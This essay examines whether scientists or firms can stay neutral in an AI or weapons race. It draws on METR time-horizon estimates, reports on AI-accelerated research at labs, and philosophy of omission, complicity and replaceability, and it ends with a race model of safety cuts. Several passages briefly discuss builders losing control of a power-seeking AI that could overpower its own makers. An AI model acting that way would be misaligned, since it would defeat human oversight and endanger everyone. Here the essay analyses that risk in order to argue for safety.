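METR measures AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. A developer that is *m* months ahead therefore has a time horizon 2^(*m*/3.6) times as long as its rival's. A six-month lead makes it about 3.2 times as long, so if the leader's model has a 27-hour horizon, the follower's has a horizon of about eight and a half hours.

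The multiple is a fairly reliable measure of test performance. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, which would put the multiple for a six-month lead between about 2.9 and 3.6. The horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, but an error that affects both developers equally does not change the ratio between their horizons.

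A six-month lead would be a bigger advantage if progress sped up. If every developer's horizon doubled every 1.8 months, a leader six months ahead would have AI that could complete tasks ten times as long as the follower's AI could. A follower that takes a fixed number of months to copy the leader's work would then fall further behind in capability.

None of this measures power. METR's main tasks have answers that can be checked, and models do worse where success depends on judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. Naam compared benchmark-based estimates with data from inside two AI companies, using a stricter standard of 80 percent success. On real work, the models managed tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after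 his adjustments, and nine minutes at Google. The benchmarks implied tasks 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

Military strength cannot be calculated from the length of the tasks a country's AI can handle, even if that length is measured perfectly. A model that handles tasks 3.2 times as long does not necessarily make its owner 3.2 times as strong militarily. A small lead in AI could be decisive if it let only one country disable its rivals' weapons, while a large lead could matter little if defenses were cheap.

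### Will the leads widen?

The best evidence that AI systems will speed up AI research comes from Anthropic, where METR staff spent 11 weeks reviewing company data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarizes their findings. By October 2026, Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR's best guess was that about 80 percent of the speed-up came from using AI in the research.

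If only one developer sped up like this, it would soon be well ahead. Suppose two developers start level, and one doubles its time horizon every 1.8 months while the other doubles its own every 3.6 months. After a year, the faster one can handle tasks ten times as long as the slower one can, and the slower one needs another year to catch up to that point. Keeping the strongest models private would help the leader, since rivals could not use or study them. It would also hide the speedup. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had barely changed.

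But Anthropic is not the only company using AI this way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 percent, though people remained central to the work. If all the leading labs speed up together, none of them will necessarily pull ahead. The cause of Anthropic's acceleration is also in dispute. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Rivals that can raise as much money could match that growth.

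Followers can catch up in several ways. Employees can change jobs and take what they know with them. Spies can steal a model. A rival can train its own model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. Less than a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the White House stepped up accusations that Chinese firms were doing this illicitly, according to @IT. Anthropic evidently thinks information could help its competitors. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company blacked out most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

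It is unclear whether followers are catching up. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, calculated that the time horizons of open models were doubling every 3.9 months and those of closed models every 5.5. At those rates, open models would catch up in less than a year. But METR's newer estimate for the frontier is 3.6 months, which would mean that open models are improving no faster than the leaders, although the two estimates use different sets of tasks. Developers are also taking longer to release the weights of their open models, increasingly for commercial reasons, and Meta has moved from open models to closed ones.

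So far, rivals have been able to close leads quickly. This is good evidence against a lasting monopoly on today's AI, but weaker evidence against one company pulling far ahead in the future, because that lead would begin with models nobody outside the company had seen.

### A race that nobody wins

Rendall and colleagues see three risks in a race between the United States and China: losing to the rival, provoking a war, and losing control of the AI, which would leave no human winner. They argue that building advanced AI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely. A race therefore leaves less time for research on making AI pursue the goals its builders intend. It also encourages secrecy, and the least cautious developer may determine the outcome for everyone.

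The risk of losing control of an AI grows with its power, since an AI able to overpower every rival government might also be able to overpower the one that built it. The claim that the winner will rule the world therefore assumes that the winner can control such an AI. How likely that is remains uncertain. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Rose Hadshar, who concluded in 2023 that it is hard to be extremely confident either that AI seeking power for its own ends poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

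The strongest reply accepts the danger and treats it as a reason to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would leave room to slow down at the critical moment and work on safety. This is a good argument if the lead is long and the leader is willing to use it up. Rendall and colleagues doubt that Washington would be willing, and add that China might attack before the lead became decisive. The lead may also be too short. If the closest follower is three months behind, the leader can delay for at most about three months of extra safety work before it loses first place.

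### Does talk of a race create one?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI development as a race could do harm even if nobody was racing, because it makes cooperation and caution look like ways to lose. They distinguished this danger from the dangers of an actual race and of somebody winning one. Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", and they note that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry.

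The two governments' behavior gives this view some support. The United States has let Nvidia ship some of its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be strange in an all-out race. China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030 and supports its developers through, among other things, a state fund of about $8 billion. But it has backed companies that give their models away, which would make little sense if it expected the first owner of superintelligence to rule everyone else.

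Published rankings can make countries feel they are racing even when the scores mean little. Chatham House, a London policy institute, criticizes one ranking that gives having a national AI strategy the same weight as the share of people who use the internet. Some rankings openly encourage governments to compete.

A race can become real even if it starts from a mistaken belief that a rival is racing. Allied physicists built an atomic bomb in a race against Germany, which had already given up trying to build one. If American officials act on the belief that China is racing to build advanced AI, Chinese officials may reasonably decide that they must race too. The critics are therefore most useful before both sides have committed themselves, when a government can still check whether its rival is racing.

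### How much room each prize leaves

If the prize is profit and several companies share it, a company that stays out gives up income, but the winners cannot dictate terms to everyone else. Abstention therefore remains workable, and the second step of the argument against neutrality fails.

If one country has a military lead, another with its own deterrent or a strong ally might still sit out the race, much as Argos sat out the early years of the war between Athens and Sparta. The leader may not let a weaker country abstain, just as Athens did not let Melos stay neutral.

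A decisive strategic advantage leaves little room to escape the outcome by staying out of the race, because the winner could reach everyone. Someone who stayed out could be neutral in Raz's sense, by affecting the racers equally, but would still have to live on the winner's terms. Even a one in ten chance that somebody will gain power over the whole world is reason enough for a person who could change the odds to care who wins.

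If the most likely outcome is that the builders lose control, which one finishes first matters less than whether any finishes before the technology is safe. A scientist could then refuse to help either side build superintelligence and still publish safety methods for both. Rendall and colleagues cite a precedent from the Cold War, when the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

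## Is staying out a choice, and is the abstainer responsible for what follows?

A physicist who turns down a weapons job has made a decision, though she may say that she took no part. Her critics will say that she therefore shares responsibility for the result. But her refusal doesn't by itself show that she decided in favor of one of the racers, or that she is to blame for what the winner does.

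### Forced and avoidable options

In *The Will to Believe* (1896), the philosopher William James distinguishes choices people can avoid from those they cannot. Someone choosing between going out with an umbrella and going out without one can avoid the choice by staying in. But James calls "Either accept this truth or go without it" a forced option, because the two alternatives cover every possibility. Princeton University's course notes on the essay, also titled *The Will to Believe*, give the general rule that an offer of the form "do X now or don't" is always forced, since declining it amounts to not doing X.

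The choice between joining A and joining B is avoidable in the same way, since a party can join neither, but the choice between joining and not joining is forced for anyone who could join. People who say that neutrality is impossible often start from the truth that a capable party must decide whether to take part, and conclude that it must take a side. That conclusion needs the further premise that deciding not to help B amounts to deciding to help A.

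In *Pensées*, his notes on religion from the 1650s, Blaise Pascal asked readers to bet on whether God exists, and imagined one replying that the right course is not to bet at all. "You must wager," he answered. "It is not optional. You are embarked." He reasoned that someone who bets on God may win eternal happiness, while someone who declines to bet has no better chance of winning it than someone who bets against. William James reasons the same way about a skeptic who waits for more evidence. If religion is true, the skeptic misses its benefits as surely as a firm disbeliever does. James compares the skeptic to a man who hesitates forever to propose to a woman, and so loses her as decisively as if he had married someone else.

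Both arguments allow three attitudes but only two results, because abstaining has the same result as one of the alternatives. A race may or may not work like that. Suppose again that A has 30 units of resources, B has 20, and a newcomer has 15 to offer.

| What the newcomer does | A's chance, if each racer's chance is its share of resources | Result, if the racer with more resources always wins |
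|---|---|---|
| Joins A | 0.69 | A wins |
| Stays out | 0.60 | A wins |
| Joins B | 0.46 | B wins |

If each racer's chance of winning is its share of resources, staying out leads to a different result from joining either side. If the stronger racer always wins, staying out has the same result as joining A, and B's supporters can fairly complain that the newcomer let A win. They could not say that to a newcomer with only 5 units, because B would have lost even with its help. The slogan is therefore closest to the truth when a large party stays out of a race that even a narrow lead is enough to win.

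James also warns that leaving a question open is itself a decision and carries its own risk. If a lab waits to find out which racer deserves its help, the race may end first. The lab will then have avoided supporting the worse side but lost its chance to help the better one.

Jean-Paul Sartre made a broader claim in *Existentialism is a Humanism* (1946), a lecture he gave in Paris in October 1945: "If I do not choose, that is still a choice." His example is a person who could marry and have children. That person has to stay single, marry without having children, or marry and have them, and is completely responsible for whichever it is. Sartre treats staying single as a separate option. By the same reasoning, a capable party that stays out of a race has chosen to stay out and is responsible for that choice, but it has not thereby chosen A or B.

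### Forbearance and abstention

Not everyone who fails to join a race has chosen to stay out of it. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright drew this distinction in *Act and Ability*, a chapter of his book *Norm and Action* (1963). On his definition, an agent forbears to do something on a given occasion if and only if the agent can do it and does not. Nobody forbears to close a window that is already closed, or to change the weather, because nobody can do either. A physicist whose government denies her a security clearance has the skills for secret work but no opportunity to use them there, so she has not forborne to do it.

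Von Wright then defines stronger senses of the word by adding conditions. In one, the agent must know that the act is possible. In a stronger one, the agent must also decide against it. In the strongest, the agent must also feel some temptation to do it, and von Wright reserves words such as "abstain" and "forsake" for this sense. Abstaining from a race, in the sense used so far, requires knowledge and a decision but no temptation.

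His definition explains why "join or do not join" is forced. If an agent has both the ability and the opportunity to do something, then doing it and forbearing to do it are the only possibilities. (He counts a failed attempt as forbearing, so a capable lab that tried to build frontier AI and failed would have forborne to build it. Requiring a decision not to act gets rid of this oddity.)

Von Wright also argues that forbearing has consequences, just as acting does. If I leave a window closed and the room gets stuffy, the stuffiness is a consequence of my leaving it closed. So abstainers cannot argue that their refusal had no consequences because refusing is not doing anything. But people can forbear only while they have the opportunity to act. Once someone else opens the window, I can no longer forbear to open it, and can only decide whether to stop them. Similarly, once a racer wins, abstainers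 can no longer stay out and have to decide whether to resist the winner.

According to *Omissions and Other Acts*, a person is responsible for omitting something only if he was able to do it, although he may be responsible for doing something that he could not have refrained from doing.

### What an abstention does in a vote

The effect of even a deliberate abstention depends on the rules. Suppose 49 members of a 100-member assembly vote for a motion, 45 vote against it and 6 abstain. The motion passes if it needs more votes for than against, but fails if it needs a majority of all members, which is 51. Under the second rule, the six abstentions have the same effect as votes against.

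Real assemblies use both kinds of rule. According to a United Nations legal opinion, the General Assembly decides important questions by two-thirds of the members "present and voting", but members can agree outside the Assembly to hold a session away from headquarters only by an absolute majority. The Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states vote on laws, treats abstentions in opposite ways depending on the subject. Under its usual procedure, an abstention counts as a vote against, according to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority*. Blocking a law takes at least four states, so three opponents cannot block it alone, however large they are, but a fourth state may complete the blocking group by abstaining. When a decision has to be unanimous, the Council of the EU says that abstentions do not prevent it. The treaty text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database,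 applies this only to members who are present or represented, so a state that wants to let a decision through without supporting it has to turn up and abstain.

Technology races have no such rules, but how a race works can have the same effect. A race usually resembles a vote in which only votes cast count, since the parties that enter determine the result. Under a treaty to stop the race, abstaining may instead have the effect of a vote against it. If the treaty takes effect only when every capable party signs, a lab that joins neither the race nor the treaty helps keep the race going, even if it wants no part in either.

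The assembly also shows why it can be difficult to blame a single abstainer. If a simple majority is enough, the six could have defeated the motion by all voting against it. If the motion needs 51 votes, any two of them could have carried it by voting for it. Under either rule, each abstainer can truthfully say that their vote alone would not have changed the result.

### Doing harm and allowing it

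Nothing so far shows that an abstainer is as responsible for a bad result as someone who helped to bring it about. Many philosophers think that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* sets out several accounts of the difference, including Philippa Foot's. On her account, people do harm if they start the sequence of events that leads to it, or keep that sequence going when it would otherwise have stopped. They merely allow harm if they remove something that would have stopped the sequence, or fail to step in. A physicist who never joins a weapons project has neither started it nor kept it going, so at worst she has allowed the harm it does.

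Quitting can be different from never taking part. Foot points out that an actor who fails to turn up spoils the performance rather than merely allowing it to be spoiled. Similarly, an engineer who takes charge of a laboratory's safety systems and then stops coming to work may do harm by doing nothing, because others rely on her.

Foot explained the moral difference by saying that people's rights against interference are generally stronger than their rights to be helped. Warren Quinn defended this in 1989 by arguing that if others could injure a man whenever they stood to gain more than he would lose, his body would in effect belong to the community and not to him. Frances Howard-Snyder objects that this argument does not specifically favor rights against interference. A rule that always protected the upper half of the body ahead of the lower half would also give people some say over themselves,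 but it would be arbitrary.

Fiona Woollard argues that for our bodies and belongings to be ours, we need protection both from other people's harmful acts and from unlimited demands to use what we have for their benefit. Morality must therefore forbid doing harm but permit allowing some of it. This is a good argument for letting scientists refuse work. If a chemist always had to take whichever job would prevent the most harm, her working life would belong to everyone else. In *On doing and allowing harm*, an interview in the online magazine 3:16 AM, Woollard says nobody can require her to justify not running a marathon. Most of what people leave undone needs no defense, contrary to Sartre's claim that we are completely responsible. But it doesn't follow that a scientist may allow a catastrophe she could easily have stopped.

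Consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, deny that the distinction between doing harm and allowing it matters in itself. James Rachels gave the best-known argument for this view in 1975. In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones goes in to drown his own cousin, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him die. Most people think Jones behaved as badly as Smith, and Rachels concludes that killing is no worse in itself than letting die.

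Quinn has a good reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains. He claims that doing harm requires a stronger justification than allowing it, and Jones has no justification at all. Quinn compares this to the right to keep the police out of one's home. That right is easier to override than the right to keep out ordinary citizens, but an unjustified break-in by the police is still at least as bad as one by anybody else. On this view, the distinction between doing and allowing harm can protect a scientist who has a serious reason to refuse, but not a firm that stays out of a race because it hopes the more brutal side will win and become a customer.

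Jonathan Bennett, who also doubted that the distinction matters in itself, added that only confused thinking could make "I could have prevented it, but I did not" seem much like "I had nothing to do with it". Abstainers tend to make this mistake when they say they stayed out. Having stayed out is a complete answer to the charge that they built the weapon, but not to the charge that they could have kept the wrong people from getting it first.

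### George the chemist

The most famous case of someone in this position comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams's half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry, is in poor health and cannot find a job. His wife works to support the family, and the strain this causes is harming their small children. An older chemist can get George a decently paid job at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he opposes such warfare. The older man answers that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the job will otherwise go to a contemporary of George's who has no scruples and would probably pursue the research with more zeal. The older man is making the offer partly because this other candidate alarms him.

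Utilitarians, who want to bring about as much well-being as possible, seem bound to tell George to take the job, because his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams traces this answer to what he calls negative responsibility, the doctrine that we are as responsible for what we fail to prevent as for what we do. He thinks every consequentialist has to accept it, because if the state of the world is all that matters, it makes no difference whether George's work causes a harm or someone else's does after he refuses.

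Williams thinks it would be wrong to tell George to take the job, and he bases this on a distinction between George's projects and other people's. He does not argue that George would merely be allowing harm by refusing, because he considers the distinction between action and inaction important but too unclear to settle hard cases. In his second example, Jim, a botanist traveling in South America, meets a captain who is about to have twenty villagers shot. The captain offers to free nineteen if Jim will shoot one himself. If Jim refuses, a soldier, Pedro, will kill all twenty. Their deaths would be an outcome of Jim's refusal in the sense that they would not all have died if he had accepted. But Jim would not have made Pedro shoot, and Williams says the captain would be lying if he claimed that Jim had left him no alternative. Likewise, George's refusal gives the keener chemist an opportunity,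 but what that chemist does with it is his own doing.

According to Williams, utilitarianism lets other people's harmful projects determine what each of us must do. This objection is stronger in a race. If everyone has a duty to keep the worst racer from winning, then the more dangerous that racer seems, the more people must work for its rival. Scientists on the other side can reason the same way. People in each country could then build a weapon they would rather not have built, having joined the work only because they feared one another.

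A utilitarian could reply that it shouldn't matter where a threat comes from. Diseases determine how doctors spend their lives, and nobody thinks this attacks their integrity. If a hostile laboratory threatens as many people as an epidemic does, a chemist who could stop it has as much reason to act. Williams has only a partial answer. He never claims that other people's projects can be ignored, and he thinks the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should shoot. He objects that the utilitarian finds this obvious and reaches it by asking the wrong questions. He would have us ask, for example, how much it matters that the villagers are actual people standing in front of Jim, while others at risk may be hypothetical, in the future or somewhere else. Most potential victims of a technology race are more like the people George's laboratory might one day harm than like the villagers, but there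 could be vastly more of them.

Some of the pressure on George also comes from how Williams set up the case. Williams concedes that such examples arbitrarily cut off other courses of action, and that George's is especially open to this objection. George might take the job and argue for limits on the research, or refuse it and campaign for a ban. Taking the job to slow the research works only if he keeps working with less zeal than his rival would have. If he needs to impress his employers to keep the post, or comes to enjoy the chemistry, most of the benefit to the outside world disappears.

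### Is refusing self-indulgent?

Critics of abstention often say that people like George care more about keeping their hands clean than about the people who will suffer. Williams discusses this as the charge of self-indulgent squeamishness, mainly in connection with Jim. He admits the charge can be unnerving. If Jim refuses, the families of the dead villagers can truthfully tell him he could have prevented it, and his discomfort seems trivial by comparison.

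Williams replies that the charge of squeamishness assumes what it needs to prove. It treats Jim's reluctance as just an unpleasant feeling, which counts for almost nothing against twenty lives. But for Jim, the feeling expresses the thought that shooting the villager would be wrong, and calling him squeamish doesn't show that the thought is mistaken. At most, it might prompt him to ask whether he seriously believes it. He doesn't need that prompt if he already sees his feelings as a utilitarian would, and the charge gives him no reason to see them that way if he doesn't.

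The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) explains integrity in this argument as a person's ability to act from his own projects and commitments instead of serving as a channel for everyone else's. Integrity in this sense is different from honesty or a clean record. A man who has built his life around opposing chemical weapons would no longer be acting from his own commitments if he treated that opposition as one satisfaction among many, to be given up whenever doing so would produce a better total. Williams is therefore not asking utilitarians to count George's integrity as one more good in that total.

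This reply defends George against the charge that his motives are trivial, but it leaves open whether his commitment is a good one. A chemist as deeply committed to winning the next war could also appeal to integrity. The reply also works less well for companies. On von Wright's account, a corporation is an agent of a kind and so can forbear, but its board can usually rewrite its purposes at a meeting. A firm that gives up a founding principle may betray its staff or customers without suffering what George would.

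Some people do refuse for the sake of their self-image, and their later conduct is some evidence of this. A scientist who declines weapons work out of concern for its victims should want to know whether her refusal protected any of them, and should be willing to help them in other ways if it did not. A scientist who cares only about keeping her own name off the project will lose interest once she has refused.

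### The participant's ledger and the abstainer's

If George takes the job, he faces a different charge, complicity, which is responsibility for contributing to a wrong committed mainly by someone else. He would be contributing to whatever the laboratory's customers did with its research. A willing substitute does not excuse the person who acts, so George could not excuse himself by saying that a keener man would have contributed more. Howard-Snyder illustrates this in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Franz, an SS officer, tortures a prisoner to death. If he had stayed home with a sore throat, his friend Hans would have done the same thing at the same time. Franz still killed the prisoner, and Hans's readiness does not make that any less wrong. Whether the person who acts is excused is a separate question from how much good a refusal does, which a substitute may greatly reduce.

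Christopher Kutz's central claim in *Complicity* (2000) is that people are accountable for a wrong if they intentionally take part in it, regardless of how much difference their own part makes. One of his main examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945. Thousands of airmen took part, and each crew added so little to the firestorm that the city would have burned without that crew. If responsibility depended on making a difference, almost none of the airmen would have been responsible.

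Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), pay more attention to degrees of blame. They argue that a contributor is more to blame the worse the main wrong is, the more freely and knowingly he acted, the more he contributed, and the more he shared the wrongdoer's purpose. George would therefore be less to blame if he took the job than the man who wanted it. They also accept that a person can be complicit and still have done the right thing overall. Aid workers faced this problem after the Rwandan genocide of 1994, when feeding refugees also helped the killers who partly controlled the camps.

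Someone can be complicit only in a wrong. A chemist who works only on antidotes, for a government that uses them only to protect people, is therefore not complicit. People disagree about whether weapons research makes someone complicit. The philosopher John Forge, for example, holds weapons designers responsible for providing the means to do harm, even if others decide how to use the weapons.

| | Participant | Abstainer |
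|---|---|---|
| The charge | Complicity in what the project does | Leaving a harm unprevented |
| What has to be true | The project did wrong, and the participant knowingly contributed | The abstainer could have made a difference, at a bearable cost, and had reason to know it |
| A poor defense | "Someone else would have done it" | "I had nothing to do with it" |
| A better defense | The project did no wrong, or taking part prevented something worse | Joining would have changed nothing, or would have meant doing wrong |

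A person can avoid all complicity in a project by staying out, but nobody can prevent every harm, because time spent preventing one is not available for the others. A physicist who joins a weapons project to stop a tyrant is also not working on malaria. If leaving harm unprevented were always as bad as causing it, everyone would be guilty of an enormous number of wrongs at every moment, and the accusation would apply equally to people who joined. The charge against abstainers therefore has to be narrower than failing to prevent harm. It can still be serious, and it matters to people who join projects they have doubts about, such as Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who went to work for Anthropic.

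### When the abstainer is to blame

Abstainers are to blame for a harm if they could have made a difference to it without sacrificing too much and had reason to know this. The first condition is harder to apply to a race than to Williams's examples. Jim can be sure that nineteen villagers will live if he agrees to shoot one, but an abstainer in a race can usually change only the odds.

If A is the worse racer and each racer's chance of winning is its share of resources, the newcomer with 15 units could have cut A's chance from 0.60 to 0.46 by joining B. If the newcomer stays out and A wins, the probability that joining would have prevented A's victory is the drop in A's chance divided by its original chance, or about 23 percent. This assumes that the newcomer's help could never have turned a victory for B into a defeat. Unlike the villagers' families, who could tell Jim that he would have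 saved lives by acting, A's victims can say only that the newcomer had a chance to improve their odds and did not take it. That is still a serious complaint if the harm is very great, but it is much weaker against a scientist among thousands whose work might have moved the odds by a tiny fraction of a percent.

Helping can harm other people as well as reduce the abstainer's income or comfort. If the only way to stop A is to build the same weapon for B, an abstainer who joins B would expose others to B's use of it and may have to do wrong to prevent a wrong. Joining is worthwhile only if B is enough of an improvement on A to justify this. Abstainers have much less excuse when they can prevent harm easily and without hurting anyone. For example, a physicist who refused to work on the Allied bomb might later have found proof that Germany had abandoned its own wartime program. Her reasons for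 refusing would not have justified withholding that proof, so she would be to blame for her silence, though not for turning down the job.

It is less clear how hard abstainers must try to find out whether they could help. Williams leaves open how far a utilitarian must search for ways to do good. A complete search would take up a scientist's whole life, so nobody can owe that much. But deliberate ignorance is no excuse, as the Victorian mathematician W. K. Clifford argued in an essay that James was answering. In Clifford's story, retold in notes from Princeton University, a shipowner has good reason to doubt that his old ship is seaworthy, but he talks himself out of his doubts and sends it to sea full of emigrants. Clifford blames him for their deaths if the ship sinks, however sincere his confidence, and considers him just as guilty if it arrives safely. A scientist who suspects that her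 help could avert a disaster, and avoids the subject so that she can keep refusing with an easy mind, is in much the same position even if the disaster never happens.

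## If someone else will do the work anyway, what does a refusal change?

People who take work they have doubts about often say that someone else would do it if they refused. This is the replaceability argument, and it has two parts:

1. If I refuse, someone else will do the same work with the same results.
2. If the results will be the same either way, I do nothing wrong by doing the work.

The factual claim that someone else will do the work can be true of one job and false of another. Even when it is true, the moral claim that this makes doing the work acceptable can be false. Franz, the SS officer in Howard-Snyder's example, had a willing substitute and still did wrong. But people who reject the moral claim still need to know to what extent others would do the work, because that determines how much good a refusal does.

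A refusal can still slow a project if the person refusing is only partly replaceable. Suppose an engineer would advance a weapons project by 10 units a year. If she refuses, there is an 80 percent chance that the laboratory will find someone else, who would advance it by 9. On average, her refusal slows the project by 10 − (0.8 × 9) = 2.8 units a year, much less than the 10 units she would have contributed.

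### Sophie's replacement

*Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill 2013) applies this reasoning to young people who want to do good. In one example, Sophie could work for a charity as a doctor in a poor country and save ten lives a week. Charity jobs are competitive, so if she turns this one down, the charity will hire someone slightly less effective, who might save nine. By taking the job, she saves only one extra life a week. If she takes a lucrative job instead and gives away two-thirds of her salary, almost all the good her donations do is extra, because whoever would otherwise have had that job would probably have given very little.

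MacAskill extends the argument to controversial careers, including work in the arms industry. In his main example, an oil company will hire an engineer whether or not Sophie applies. She would probably cause no more emissions than whoever the company would otherwise hire, so nobody is worse off if she takes the job, and the people who receive her donations are better off. He also cites Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews. Schindler deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than a replacement would have.

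MacAskill does not think the moral claim justifies every career. He rules out careers he calls reprehensible, such as being a hit man or a concentration camp guard, because the moral objections to them are much stronger. He also accepts, for the sake of argument, that integrity gives George the chemist a strong reason to refuse. And he acknowledges that a trader who speculates in wheat will not hurt exactly the same people as the trader she displaced, so she can't say that nobody is worse off because of her. He thinks her career can still be the better choice if the harm is an unintended side effect and she does enough good with the money.

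His argument works best for people who do their jobs no better than their replacements would. An employer that chooses well hires the best candidate, so Sophie saves one more life a week than the next doctor would. Likewise, a gifted weapons designer advances the weapon more than the next designer would. She could work badly on purpose, as Schindler did, but a laboratory in a race has a strong incentive to notice.

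### Glover's chemist and the hundred bandits

*Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover 2003), the Polish translation of a paper Glover published in English in 1975, discusses a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist admits it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover points out that if this is a good excuse, it excuses almost any wrong, since somebody will always be willing to run a gas chamber. But he thinks people who judge acts mainly by their results, as he does, will find the argument very hard to answer.

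Glover answers by looking for results that the scientist has left out. The scientist could look for more useful research, while the other applicants probably don't choose their work for its usefulness. If he takes the job, colleagues who respect him may think better of weapons research. If he refuses on principle, he does a little to discredit it, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he took the job planning to work slowly, he would have to deceive his employers for years, and the habit could spread to the rest of his life. Glover concedes that these side effects won't always settle the matter. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might have good enough reasons to accept.

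Some people reject the excuse that someone else will do the work anyway, whatever the results of refusing. Glover calls their view the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's declaration that lies may come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. Glover admires people who live this way but doubts that they always act rightly, because their refusal may leave others worse off.

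Another objection concerns fairness. Glover thinks it is unfair to stop helping others push a car, because that makes their work harder, but not unfair to skip voting in an election that one's party will win anyway. Pomona College's lecture notes, *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019), object that people who worry about fairness think unfairness is bad even when it burdens nobody. On that view, a chemist who gets a job because her colleagues boycotted it may be taking unfair advantage of their restraint, even if the research would have gone ahead without her.

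Glover treats "my part is too small to matter" as a separate excuse. Whether it works depends on how small contributions add up. In an election, a candidate whose rival has 1,000 votes loses with 999 and wins with 1,001, so one vote changes the result only when the count is very close. During an electricity shortage, one person's heater might lengthen everyone's power cut by a hundredth of a second. Nobody would notice that, but a great many heaters could add up to a much longer cut.

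For harms like the power cut, Glover proposes the principle of divisibility: if 100 similar acts together cause a noticeable harm, each act causes a hundredth of it. He defends this with a story about 100 bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. A week later they have moral doubts about doing it again, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No bandit noticeably harms any villager, yet the villagers are as hungry as before. Anyone who counts imperceptible harms as zero has to say that none of the bandits did anything wrong the second time.

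A technology race combines both kinds of case. One scientist among thousands will rarely change who finishes first, just as one voter rarely changes who wins an election. But each scientist's work can move the finishing date slightly. If 1,000 equally productive scientists together bring a weapon forward by 1,000 days, the principle makes each of them responsible for about one day. This does not answer the point about replacement, because if a substitute would have done a scientist's share just as quickly, the weapon would have arrived on the same day without her.

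### Where replacements come from

A refusal changes nothing only if someone equally good is free to start immediately. When a skill is scarce, the substitute usually already has a job. A bomb laboratory that loses a physicist may hire one from a radar project, which then has to find its own replacement or do without. The chain of replacements ends when an employer leaves a post empty or someone new enters the field.

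Simple supply and demand shows how much labor the field as a whole loses when one person refuses. The refusal makes qualified people slightly scarcer, so pay rises a little, which attracts some people into the field and leads employers to cut some posts. If the number of posts falls by *d* percent for each 1 percent rise in pay, and the number of qualified people willing to work rises by *s* percent, one refusal removes *d* / (*d* + *s*) of a worker from the field. If *d* and *s* are both 1, it removes half a worker. If *s* is only 0.1, because training takes ten years, while *d* stays at 1, it removes about nine-tenths. A government that will pay almost anything to fill its posts has a *d* close to zero, so it can replace nearly everyone who refuses, as long as higher pay attracts somebody.

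This calculation assumes that all workers are equally good and that replacements start at once. If an equally talented substitute starts six months late, the project still loses six months of that person's work. In a close enough race, that loss could decide who wins.

A firm that supplies a racer is in much the same position as an employee, since the racer can look for another supplier. A firm that is itself racing has no employer to replace it. If it leaves, its staff and customers will probably go to rivals or to a new entrant, and the remaining racers may speed up, slow down or take different risks. What its refusal changes therefore depends on how the race would go without it.

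### Does an extra team make a race more dangerous?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build a powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI succeeds equals the winner's safety level; otherwise, the AI causes a disaster. As mentioned earlier, a team values its own success at 1 and a rival's at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

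In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own. If a team cuts its safety level by a small amount *x*, its chance of winning rises by *x*/*μ*. Winning rather than having a rival win is worth the team's safety level times *e*. But the team would have won with probability 1/*n* anyway, and in that case the cut adds *x* to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when the safety level is *μ*/(*en*), or at 1 if *μ*/(*en*) is greater than 1. Additional teams therefore make everyone less careful, because each team is less likely to win and its safety cut adds risk only if it wins.

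The next table applies the formulas to teams with the greatest enmity (*e* = 1) and a capability range twice as wide as the range of safety levels (*μ* = 2).

| What the teams know | Risk with 2 teams | Risk with 3 teams | Risk with 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% | 60% |
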